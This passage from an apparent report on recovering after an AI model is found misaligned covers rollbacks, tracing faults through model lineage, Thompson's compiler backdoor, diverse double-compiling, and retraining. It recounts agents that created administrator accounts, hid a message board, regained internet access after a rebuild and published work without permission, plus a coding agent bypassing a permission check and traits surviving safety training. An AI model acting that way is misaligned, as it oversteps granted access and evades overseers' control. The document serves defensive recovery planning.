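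### Getting the older model to run

Besides the weights, a checkpoint may record the position in the data and the recent history of adjustments, which help only when training resumes. Much of what a working model needs is usually stored elsewhere:

| What else the model needs | What happens if it is missing or wrong |
|---|---|
| Tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens | With different numbering, the model receives nonsense |
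| Serving software that fits the model's design | Nobody can send the model a request |
| System prompt | The model runs but may behave differently |
| Tools, such as search or a code runner | The model can answer questions but can't act as an agent |
| Safety filters on requests and answers | Harmful material gets through, or the filters block ordinary work |
| Matching hardware | The model runs slowly, or not at all until engineers adapt the software |

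The software and hardware used to run models change constantly. Engineers drop support for old designs from the serving code, and companies replace old chips with new ones that need different kernels. If nobody has run the earlier model for six months, staff may spend days getting it to work. Rolling back GPT-4o took about 24 hours, even though the previous version had been in use a few days earlier.

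A customer who goes back to an older Claude model may also have to go back to an older version of the interface through which their programs reach it. In an October 2026 version, Anthropic removed three settings that control how varied a model's answers are, and requests that use them in that version return an error.

Different parts of a system may also need separate rollbacks. On Replit's service, rolling back either the live database or the application's code leaves the other unchanged. To return both to the same moment, the user has to restore the database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the application again. An AI developer has to match the versions of many more parts.

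Knight Capital made its losses worse by rolling back its software incorrectly. It stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 staff moved the part that counted completed shares, which had controlled when Power Peg stopped, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 the company installed new code that reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so orders carrying that signal activated the defective old function there on August 1.

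While the orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, in effect rolling them back. But the incoming orders still carried the signal, so they activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC also describes an earlier accident at Knight, in which a trading desk kept using data from a weekend recovery test in October 2011 after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

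The old code at Knight had become dangerous because the system around it had changed. An older AI model could cause similar trouble if staff connected it to tools, permissions and automatic approvals designed for its successors. A developer should therefore test a restored model in isolation before giving it real work, even if it behaved well in the past.

### Checking what the suspect models made

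Restoring A leaves the developer with nine months of work that B, C and D produced between month 4 and month 13. Staff would have to check:

- training data that these models wrote, filtered or graded, including data collected for the model after D;
- training environments and the programs that grade attempts in them;
- code for training, serving and monitoring, including kernels;
- safety tests, and the results that led the company to release C and D;
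- smaller models trained on their output, and versions adapted for particular customers;
- memories, saved skills and workflows that agents running on A would otherwise inherit;
- passwords, keys and permissions that their agents held, created or changed;
- logs and lineage records, which a suspect agent may have edited;
- research decisions that people based on their analyses.

Lermen's estimate suggests that staff could read only a tiny fraction of this, but the lineage makes the job manageable. Gong and colleagues describe the lineage as a graph in which each point is a version of a model, data set or tool, and each arrow shows that one came from another. Staff could follow the arrows forward from the corrupted filter to list everything the fault could have reached.

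The list would include many items without the fault, because an arrow shows only that the fault could have spread that way. Staff would have to test each descendant to find out whether it inherited the fault. Gong and colleagues also want records to distinguish descendants that passed a test from those that nobody tested or that are no longer available. A hurried team could easily treat all three groups as free of the fault.

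Removing the original fault doesn't undo its effects. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check. If it saves the trick as a reusable skill, later agents may use it, and a model trained on their work may learn it. Deleting the first agent's memory would then do little, because the trick could remain in the saved skill and the new model.

Inspection may fail even when staff have time for it. Gong and colleagues cite research showing that a model can pass on a trait through data it generates, even if the data doesn't openly express that trait. They also cite experiments in which hidden harmful behaviour survived later safety training. Throwing away data that D wrote would therefore be safer than inspecting it, and giving D more safety training would be a poor substitute for rolling back. Code is easier to check because people can read it,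 test it and compare it with the version from month 3, although an expert can hide a flaw in code too.

The company could avoid much of the checking by discarding everything from the past nine months, but it would also lose good security fixes and useful research. Gong and colleagues prefer to isolate or recheck the affected items and keep the rest where possible. That seems right for ordinary code with a clear history. If the company suspects deliberate sabotage, it should probably discard more than it needs to of its training data, monitoring software and anything that controls access, since one missed item could put the fault into the next model. If the machines are suspect, it also has to rebuild them.

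Research offers little guidance on this step. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers related to agents that learn from their own experience and found only sparse evidence about repairing the descendants of a fault. They also point out that recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because an attacker needs to find only one path that works, while defenders must deal with every place where the fault could become active again.

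Some descendants may be outside the company. The long-running OpenAI model published work on GitHub without permission, including a new training method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Another developer's model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced one of the entries that built on it. The method was useful and seems to have done no harm, but if it had contained a hidden flaw, OpenAI could not have removed the flaw by rolling back its own systems.

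### Deciding when to move forward

The company will eventually want to use a newer model again, either a repaired D or a successor. To do this safely, it needs to know what caused the fault, have a test that would catch it, and have cleared the descendants that feed into the new model.

After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran them with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the bad actions than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

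This led OpenAI to restore limited access. Several weeks later it reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. The evidence is encouraging but thin. OpenAI acknowledges that the model might not repeat a bad action in a second run, partly because the situations were recreated imperfectly. One of the "low severity" cases was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine if it had not timed out. OpenAI also wrote the tests and judged the results itself.

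Gong and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a failure is gone or the current tests just don't detect it. They suggest letting the repaired system keep learning and then testing it again, because some faults return only after further training. The developer in the example would therefore run the new tests at intervals while training the next model, and keep A ready until well after that model's release.

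### Whether a company would accept the cost

The AI companies in these cases lost little by rolling back. OpenAI returned to a version of GPT-4o that users had been happy with the week before, and its long-running model had few users. The developer in the example would lose a year of progress while its rivals kept improving their models. If those models matched D in month 12 and improved at the same pace, by month 16 they would handle tasks 16 times as long as A could.

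A rollback would also hurt customers. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and advises customers to test their applications on the replacement well before that date. In an emergency, it might not be able to give any notice. Model A would fail at much of the work that customers' products relied on the newer model D to do, and some customers would leave permanently.

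A fix that is easier than rolling back will often seem good enough. When OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 had inherited the goblin habit, it kept the model and added an instruction to suppress the habit. That was sensible for a harmless quirk, but a company could be tempted to treat a serious fault the same way, because the model would immediately look better to customers. The fault would still be in the model's weights.

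A partial rollback might be easier to accept. The company could return to A for work that shapes future models, such as writing training data and changing monitoring code, and keep selling D to customers under tighter restrictions. This would protect much of its income and stop the fault from spreading further into the stack. Continuing to sell D would be irresponsible if it were also dangerous in customers' hands. A partial rollback would also take the best model away from the company's own researchers, who may be the most reluctant to lose it.

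A company would probably go back a few weeks for an obvious fault, as OpenAI did within days after its users complained. It would be much less likely to go back a year because of circumstantial evidence, unless a government, major customers or its own staff pressed it to. The decision would be easier if the company had agreed in advance what evidence would trigger a rollback and already knew that the older model worked.

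## Rebuilding software and infrastructure from trusted parts

A rollback helps only if the company can still trust the machines where it restores the older model. If an intruder or a misaligned model may have altered those machines, staff have to rebuild them. They could wipe the disks and restore the programs from a backup, but the backup may contain the same alterations.

The alternative is to rebuild the programs from source code, the readable text that programmers write. A compiler turns this text into an executable, a file of machine instructions that is very hard for people to read. Anyone who rebuilds a system this way has to trust the compiler as well as the source code. But the compiler is also an executable, and an earlier compiler produced it.

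### Thompson's compiler

A compiler can contain a flaw that appears nowhere in its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in three steps how this can happen in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His example was the Unix compiler for the programming language C.

The first step is to solve a student puzzle by writing a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also include any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.

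The second step is that a compiler can retain information after programmers delete it from the source. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so they use each version to compile the next. Suppose they want it to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab, which is character 11 in the standard table. The existing compiler has no value for \v, so they write 11 into the source and compile it. The new executable converts \v to 11, so they can now replace the number in the source with \v itself. The number no longer appears in the source, but each later version of the compiler gets it from the version used to compile it.

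In the third step, Thompson used this to hide a bug. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed the change, so he added another bug, which detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and put both bugs into the result. He compiled this version, installed it as the official compiler and deleted both bugs from the source. From then on, the compiler put both bugs into every new compiler built from the clean source, and it still added Thompson's password when it compiled the clean source of the login program.

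A company that deleted its suspect programs and recompiled everything from clean source code could therefore restore the flaw even if it made no mistakes. Reading the source more carefully would not help. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. He added that he could have planted the flaw in other programs that handle programs, or even in a processor's microcode, and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels.

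Most tampering is much simpler than this. If an intruder replaces a finished program with a malicious one, staff can usually detect it by recompiling the source and comparing the results. Thompson's attack is fragile. David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), points out that the hidden code has to keep recognising the compiler as programmers change it. If it fails once, the next version won't contain the hidden code. But an attacker can hide several triggers in several places, and a programmer who notices one misfiring may mistake it for an ordinary compiler defect and work around it.

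### Checking a compiler with a second one

Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. The defender wants to know whether a compiler executable, A, really came from its supposed source code. Besides A and its source, the defender needs the source of A's parent, the compiler that supposedly produced A, and a trusted compiler, T, from somewhere else. The defender then does three things:

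1. Compile the parent's source code with T, which gives a fresh copy of the parent.
2. Compile A's source code with this fresh parent.
3. Compare the result with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) stands for the executable that compiler X makes from source code s, the test is whether

c(source of A, c(source of parent, T)) = A

The fresh parent's machine code will normally differ from the original parent's because different compilers produced them. But both came from the same source code, so they should behave identically and produce the same file when they compile the same input. If A contained Thompson's bug, the two files would differ, because T had no such bug to pass on.

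Wheeler proved that diverse double-compiling works if its assumptions hold. He also tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that contained a deliberate attack. The trusted compiler, T, does not have to be a good one. It can be slow and even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this test. Wheeler stresses in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that an attacker now has to corrupt both T and the compiler being tested, A, and that the defender can choose T after the attack.

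A match proves only that the source code and the executable correspond. People can then read the source code instead of the machine code, but they still have to read it, because the test will pass even if the source openly contains something unwelcome. This is a serious limit for AI companies, since AI now writes most of their new code and staff could prove that a program matches its source without anyone knowing what the source does.

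The method also requires builds that staff can repeat exactly. Wheeler recommends first trying to regenerate A by its original process. He found that this often fails because many organisations' records leave out necessary details, such as a setting or a library version. A company with incomplete records can't tell whether the failure comes from tampering or poor record-keeping, so it is better to find the gaps before an emergency.

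### Starting from 357 bytes

Diverse double-compiling still requires a compiler that the defender can trust. One way to get such a compiler is to start with a program small enough for a person to check in full, use it to build a slightly larger program, and continue up to a modern compiler. Programmers call software bootstrappable if they can build it this way, without any ready-made executable that nobody can rebuild from source.

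Guix, a volunteer project that produces a Linux-based operating system, has taken this furthest. In 2018 it built everything from about 250 MB of ready-made executables, which *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) described as next to impossible to inspect. By 2023 its chain of builds started from a single 357-byte program, according to Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap*. More than 22,000 software packages now depend on that program.

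The small program hex0 converts pairs of typed digits into the corresponding bytes. Its own source code is a list of such pairs, with a comment explaining what each instruction does. The pair 58, for example, makes the processor fetch one item from memory. Each pair becomes exactly one byte, so a patient person can compare the source with the executable by hand. For this reason, the Guix manual counts the executable itself as source code.

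From there, the chain runs roughly as follows:

1. hex0 builds a series of slightly more convenient tools, ending with M2-Planet, a very simple compiler.
2. M2-Planet builds Mes, which includes a fuller C compiler.
3. Mes builds TinyCC, a small but practical C compiler.
4. TinyCC builds an old version of GCC, which builds newer ones.
5. GCC and the tools around it build the rest of the system.

The news site LWN titled its 2023 report *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap*. The "almost" is fair because the process also used a ready-made 25 MB program, over 70,000 times as large as hex0, to direct the first builds. At the time of the announcement, the chain worked only on x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers, and work remained on parts including the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A readable starting point also doesn't mean that anybody has read the source code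 of 22,000 packages.

The project's history also shows that this kind of skill can be lost. In the early 1990s, programmers had worked out much of this for the GNU tools, the free software that Guix builds on, but much of the practice had been forgotten by the time the Guix developers tried to recreate it. Other programmers had also unintentionally made the job harder. GCC began to require a compiler for a second language, C++, in 2013, and a basic system library began to require Python in 2018.

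People lost this recovery skill because they rarely needed it, and AI played no part. They regained it when a community that had grown from two people to about a hundred in six years rebuilt the chain, partly with old compilers whose source code had survived. This is good evidence that such a loss need not be permanent, but rebuilding took years, so a company in an emergency would have to use a chain that somebody else had already finished.

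### What these methods reach in an AI stack

Both methods work best on the layers of the AI development stack between the chips and the model weights. Staff can't easily check whether a chip matches its intended design, and model weights have no source code for them to read.

| Layer | Can staff rebuild or check it from source code? | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and ordinary system tools | Yes | Source code that few people have read |
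| Operating-system kernel | Largely | The existing kernel on which they run the rebuild |
| Chip makers' drivers and compilers | Only if they have the source code | The chip maker, if they don't |
| Training and serving code | Yes | Code that AI wrote, unless people review it |
| Chips and firmware | Mostly no | The designer and the factory |
| Weights | No | The data and the training process |

Wheeler thinks people could in principle apply diverse double-compiling to hardware, but he sees two obstacles. The first is that no simple test shows whether a finished chip matches its design, whereas it is easy to check whether two files are identical. X-ray imaging may eventually help with this. The second is that chip designers buy ready-made blocks whose contents they often cannot legally inspect.

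AI has begun to help design chips too. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, its first chip, and said its models had helped take the design from first draft to factory-ready in nine months. Nothing suggests that the models introduced a fault. But if a company came to suspect a model that had helped design its chips, recompiling its software would not remove a fault in the hardware, so the company would have to move its work to other chips.

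Staff can't apply the exact comparison to weights either. Large training runs rarely produce identical weights twice, because thousands of chips may add up numbers in a slightly different order each time and the rounding differences build up. Yet models may pass on hidden traits through training data, much as each compiler passed on the number 11 in Thompson's second step. A team that distrusts a model's weights would have to retrain the model on data it trusts.

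Like a compiler, a coding agent turns a person's request into a program. Two agents given the same request will write different programs, so comparing their output bit for bit would be pointless. But agents mostly write source code, which people with enough time and skill can check without the special methods needed against Thompson's attack.

### The British Library had its data but nowhere to put it

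Trusted compilers are only a small part of rebuilding an organisation's computing. The British Library had secure copies of its digital collections when criminals attacked it in October 2023, but it could not restore its services because the attackers had destroyed some of the servers that ran them. TechRadar's *The British Library suffered a cyber attack last year* reports that the Library had to rebuild its infrastructure before it could bring the collections back.

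The attackers copied about 600 GB of files and demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth around £600,000. The Library refused to pay, and the attackers published the files. But the Library's own review found that losing the servers did the most damage, ArtsProfessional reported. The attackers had destroyed them partly to make recovery harder.

Old software made the rebuild much slower. According to Professional Security, the review found that the Library could not buy or restore some older systems because nobody supported them anymore. Others would not run on modern servers or with modern security controls. Even a perfect copy of such a program is of little use, so staff had to find another way to do what it did.

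Databarracks' *Key resilience lessons* reports that the Library set up interim services while it rebuilt its core systems. It planned to finish by July 2025 but missed that date, and the cost has reached at least £7 million. Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (May 2026) reports that the Library was still restoring systems more than two years after the attack. Databarracks sells backup and recovery services, so it has an interest in publicising such cases, but the delays are not in doubt.

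A leading AI company would probably do much better than the Library. It has far more money, its systems are newer, and its engineers usually keep configuration files that software can use to set up new machines. But its software ages much faster. The Library's trouble came from systems neglected for years, whereas at an AI company a two-year-old model may already be a legacy system. The company also needs machines it can trust to rebuild on. If the suspect machines are the only ones large enough to run its models, it has to clean them a section at a time and keep the clean sections apart from the rest.

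### Engineers who could not reach their own repair tools

Engineers sometimes can't make a simple repair even when nobody has destroyed or altered anything. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook's engineers explained the next day that someone doing routine maintenance had run a command to check the capacity of the network between the company's data centres, and the command had disconnected all of them. A tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

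The engineers normally used the network itself to repair it, so they couldn't reach the data centres remotely. The failure had also taken down Facebook's part of the internet's address system, which many of the company's internal tools relied on. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access.

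OpenAI had a similar failure on December 11, 2024, when ChatGPT and its other services were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. The company had installed a new monitoring service that made every machine send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the software engineers use to manage a cluster of machines. These requests overloaded the control plane. OpenAI had tried the change on a test cluster first, but the problem appeared only on larger clusters.

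OpenAI's engineers identified the cause within minutes and knew they had to remove the monitoring service, but they needed the control plane to do it, and the control plane was too overloaded to respond. They shrank the clusters, blocked other traffic to the control plane and gave it more computing power until they could remove the service. OpenAI later planned an emergency route that would let engineers reach the control plane even when it was overloaded.

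In both cases the staff had the skills they needed and the systems were intact, but they lost hours because their repair tools depended on the thing that had broken. AI agents can easily become another such dependency. OpenAI's researchers already rely on agents to troubleshoot their infrastructure, and those agents run on clusters like the ones they help to repair. If the clusters fail, or if the company has to switch the agents off because it suspects them, the engineers lose their most convenient source of help when they most need it. A company can reduce this risk cheaply by keeping its manuals, passwords and a basic set of tools on separate machines.

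### What OpenAI rebuilt after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure twice in July 2026, because the first rebuild did not fix the cause. That part was a service that supplied software packages to research machines, and agents had been using it as their message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' heavy use caused an outage on July 4. Security staff closed one weakness, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. The company then resumed its security tests. By July 8 the agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet.

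The staff rebuilt the service competently enough, but they did not understand what they were recovering from. The same models went back to work on a service that still had other weaknesses. One team had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not realise how significant this was.

The second response began after an alert on July 19 and went much further. OpenAI says in its technical report that it stopped the test behind the incident and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. It also began fully rebuilding the cluster, the system that managed it, the database and the storage. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They later removed the package service from that environment.

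OpenAI also had to find every copy of the models. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models responsible for most of the activity and locked down their weights. On July 25 it stopped training and running the main model and everything derived from it. But on July 29 it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which was still in light use. Good lineage records would make such a search faster. Without them, a company might rebuild all its machines and then load a suspect model onto them.

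The investigation ran alongside the rebuild. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour independently. Investigators at OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that they had both found the same stolen credentials, which helped show that they were working on the same incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a similar but smaller recovery, in which the company fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials.

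Both companies used AI for the work. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's staff were already reconstructing events with their own open-source models when OpenAI first contacted them. OpenAI used its own models to search its critical infrastructure for further weaknesses. The incident is therefore a useful example of recovery with AI help, but it can't show whether people could have done the same work without it, or how much longer they would have taken.

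Rebuilding also took a long time. In late August, more than five weeks after the second rebuild began, OpenAI said that some research work was slowly resuming while other work needed further upgrades. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company restarts each kind of work separately, under restrictions, and is writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Given what happened after the first rebuild, the rules for approving restarts may matter as much as those for stopping runs.

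### Falling back from AI-written kernels

To rebuild a program, engineers need source code they trust. If AI wrote the only good version, they have to use an older version or write another. The kernels for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip are a good example, because OpenAI has measured how much faster some of them run than the versions they replaced.

Jalapeño is a chip for inference, not training. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares AI-written and expert-written code for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Attention blocks relate each token to earlier ones, and mixture-of-experts blocks send each token through only some sections of the model. The AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the expert-written code. OpenAI notes that these figures are for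 the selected blocks, not the whole model.

If OpenAI came to distrust the AI-written versions, it could go back to the ones that its experts wrote. Suppose the replaced blocks take up 60% of the model's running time with the fast versions, and the old versions are 1.6 times slower. The other 40% of the work is unaffected, so the new running time is

0.4 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 1.36

times the old one. The whole model runs 1.36 times slower, not 1.6 times. More generally, if the blocks take up a share f of the running time and the old versions are s times slower, the running time rises by a factor of 1 + f × (s − 1). The 60% is an invented figure, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it:

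| Share of running time in the replaced blocks | Old versions 1.5 times slower | 1.6 times slower | 1.8 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 60% | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.48 |
| 90% | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.72 |

At 1.36, OpenAI would need 36% more chips to serve the same number of users, or could serve about a quarter fewer with the chips it has. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the electricity available to OpenAI's data centres limits it more than money does, so it could not just switch on more chips. The loss would be expensive and customers would notice it. But the service would still run, only more slowly, and a company that seriously suspected sabotage should accept that.

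Other kernels have no human-written version to go back to. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no kernels of its own for multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving form of attention used by the Chinese company DeepSeek, before it tested DeepSeek's model on the new chip. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then wrote them without help from the company's kernel engineers.

People outside OpenAI understand this calculation. DeepSeek has described the method publicly and released kernels for it that run on Nvidia chips. OpenAI's engineers could use these as a guide, but they would have to write a version for the Jalapeño chip themselves. According to Shan and colleagues, some Jalapeño kernels are about 3,000 lines long and written in a style close to machine instructions.

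A plain version would be much easier to write but might run much slower. If the missing kernel accounted for 20% of the running time and its plain replacement took ten times as long, the whole model would take 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8 times as long to run. Losing one kernel with no good predecessor could therefore slow the model more than giving up all the AI-written improvements in the previous example.

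OpenAI may already have slower versions of many kernels. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how the company's AI system starts from kernels that give correct answers and then makes them faster. Saving each starting version would take almost no effort. The saved version would be a sound fallback if a person had written or carefully checked it, but a doubtful one if the suspect model had written it.

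Kernels are also easier to check than most AI-written code, because each one performs a well-defined calculation. Staff can run the fast and plain versions on the same inputs and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences. OpenAI already tests its kernels for correctness. These tests should catch almost any accidental error, but they could miss code that misbehaves only on a rare input an attacker has chosen, just as ordinary tests of Thompson's login program would have missed his password.

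Human-written kernels will probably become less useful with time. OpenAI says that each new family of models still needs new kernels, and that its team used Codex to get three models it had not originally planned for running at high performance on Jalapeño within two months. If AI writes both the first version and the fast one for each new model, the expert-written kernels will eventually fit only models that nobody uses, even if no one decides to give up the fallback.

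For now, OpenAI could avoid the problem by not using the chip. It plans to put the first Jalapeño chips into its data centres at the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most production to come late in 2027. OpenAI says it will keep using large numbers of chips from Nvidia and other suppliers. As long as it keeps enough of them, and keeps its models running on them, losing all the Jalapeño kernels would reduce its capacity, but it could still run its models.

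## Retraining a model from preserved data and records

If a company distrusts its model's weights and has no sound checkpoint to restore, it has to run the training pipeline again, even after rebuilding its software.

In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) describe training as a chain of computations that turn earlier items, such as raw text, into later ones, such as weights. Their group at the University of Waterloo wants to build search models from public material alone, so it counts a model as "fully open and sovereign" only if everything upstream of it is public. A company could apply a similar test to its own models, since it can retrain one only if it has kept, or can recreate, everything upstream.

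### What the team needs

| What the team needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The training data, exactly as the programs read it | A script that recreates the data may produce something different |
| The order of the data | The team can't repeat the run, and a bad shuffle can harm training |
| Code for preparing data, training and testing | The team has to write it again from descriptions |
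| The settings of every stage | The run may become unstable or waste months of computing |
| The versions of all the software | A newer library may change the results or refuse to run the code |
| Enough chips of a type that the code supports | Engineers have to adapt the code, and perhaps the settings too |
| The tasks and graders for later training | The team gets only a base model, which is hard to direct |
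| A log of what people changed during the run | Nobody knows which settings applied when, or which remedies failed |

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released most of this for its Olmo 3 family of models. The release, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), includes the text the models trained on, the programs that cleaned it, the code for training and testing, the data for later training, intermediate checkpoints and training logs.

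Later training takes less time than pretraining, so its importance is easy to underrate. It took about nine of the 56 days that Ai2 spent on its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights). But the team had to run some stages several times with different settings, because theory offers little guidance on which will work. A further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips then raised the model's score on one instruction-following test from 47.6 to 68.1, and its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6. A company that had saved its pretraining data but lost the tasks and graders used in later training might recreate a model with the same factual knowledge but quite different behaviour.

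### How close a copy the team needs

The team might want identical weights, a model that behaves equivalently, or merely a useful model. These goals need very different records.

Identical weights are hard to get because rounding depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing happens in their much longer sums.

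Training magnifies these tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that a retrained model may get individual questions wrong that the earlier version got right, even with the same settings.

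Engineers can prevent this if they plan for it. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose every step outsiders can repeat, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware. Many training programs already have a "deterministic" mode, but it guarantees the same result only on the same machine. OPEN-1B goes further in three ways:

- Every chip adds numbers in the same fixed order.
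- Each random number depends only on a starting seed and its position in the sequence, so the number of chips makes no difference.
- The data forms one fixed sequence, which stays the same if the team adds or removes machines.

The developers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. An outsider can load a checkpoint, replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one. No ordinary computer could repeat the whole run, so the developers want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

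This slows the chips somewhat. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior*, fixing the order of addition in one set of kernels made them about 20% slower at multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers in a model. DeepSeek seems to have done better, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeatable kernels for training and serving with minimal loss of speed. Its developers wanted them partly for debugging. Companies can therefore probably repeat a run bit for bit if they prepare before it starts, but they can't add this ability to a run that has already finished.

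A company recovering from a compromise would seldom want identical weights anyway, because a fault that came from the data would reappear in an identical model. Exact replay is more useful for checking whether somebody tampered with a checkpoint or added data that the records leave out. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and that probabilistic checks could miss it.

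Equivalent behaviour is a more sensible goal for a company with customers. The team would compare the new model's test results with saved results from the old one, allowing for chance. Ettinger and colleagues found that when they repeated a test on the same model, the standard deviation of the scores averaged about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point drop after retraining could therefore easily be chance on GPQA but would probably be real on MMLU. Equal average scores wouldn't guarantee that a customer's product still worked, because the two models could fail on different questions.

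A team that only wants a useful model needs the fewest records, because it can choose a different design, use other data and leave out whatever it no longer understands. Such a model may be enough if the team needs a trustworthy assistant for the rest of the recovery.

### Whether documentation is enough

A written recipe leaves out much of what happens in a long training run. The clearest public account of such a run is a detailed retrospective from Marin, an open project that started at Stanford University, on training its 32-billion-parameter model.

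Marin began the run on four groups of Google's chips, which Google could take back at any time. When spare capacity ran out, the team moved to three groups and reduced the number of examples per step from 8,192 to 7,680 so that it would divide by three. It later moved to a different type of chip and changed the number back. Anyone repeating the run exactly would have to repeat these changes, although none of them was meant to improve the model.

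The larger problem was that the error kept jumping. Some outside observers told the team that the run was doomed. Engineers limited the size of each adjustment, then added another filter, which they accidentally switched off for a few thousand steps. After 80,000 steps the jumps became unavoidable. The team rebuilt part of the saved training state and tried a different method of adjusting the weights, but each remedy helped only briefly. The engineers finally added QK-norm, a change to the model's design that keeps some of the model's internal numbers from growing too large. They kept the existing weights, and the jumps stopped.

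A different mistake appeared near the end, when the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a set of school mathematics problems. Answers from the test had got into the training data in a different format, so the standard format didn't match what the model had learned. Marin's engineers had already corrected the program that prepared the data, but the cluster was still using a copy made before the correction, so the model read the wrong data even though the code in their records was right. They also found that their method of shuffling the data could produce long runs of similar material. They went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last stage, discarding work on about 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the 6.4 trillion behind the finished model.

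No single settings file describes this run, so repeating it would require the log. A team that only wanted a comparable model could ignore most of the history and use QK-norm and the better shuffle from the start. It would probably get a model at least as good, with much less trouble. The log would be useful to that team mainly as a record of what failed.

The same episode is evidence against relying on documents alone, because judging when a written warning applies depends partly on tacit knowledge. Ai2 and others had already reported that QK-norm made large runs more stable. Marin's engineers knew this but left QK-norm out because their smaller model and a trial of a larger one had been stable without it.

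Meta's OPT-175B, trained in late 2021 and released in May 2022, is an older example. Meta published the model's code, a technical paper and a 114-page logbook written by the engineers on call. In *OPT-175B*, Lockwood values the logbook as a rare view of how people keep a large run going. During the two months of training, staff restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines.

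Lockwood's figures also give a sense of how much time such trouble takes. The run needed 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and each of its 992 chips did about 1.47 × 10¹⁴ a second. Without interruptions it would have taken

4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds,

or about 34 days. It actually ran from November 5 to January 6, which is 63 days. A planner who had only the chip count and the speed would have allowed about half the time. Public accounts don't even agree on the basic facts, since some give 1,024 chips, and one of the model's creators said that training took 56 days.

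Software now does some of this work without people. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, and the run had 419 failures in 54 days. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* says engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because automation handled the rest. Ordinary software can restart a job after a chip fails, so a team working without AI models could still automate that task. Deciding what to do about an unstable run, as Marin's engineers had to, is much harder to automate with ordinary software.

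### Whether the saved code still runs

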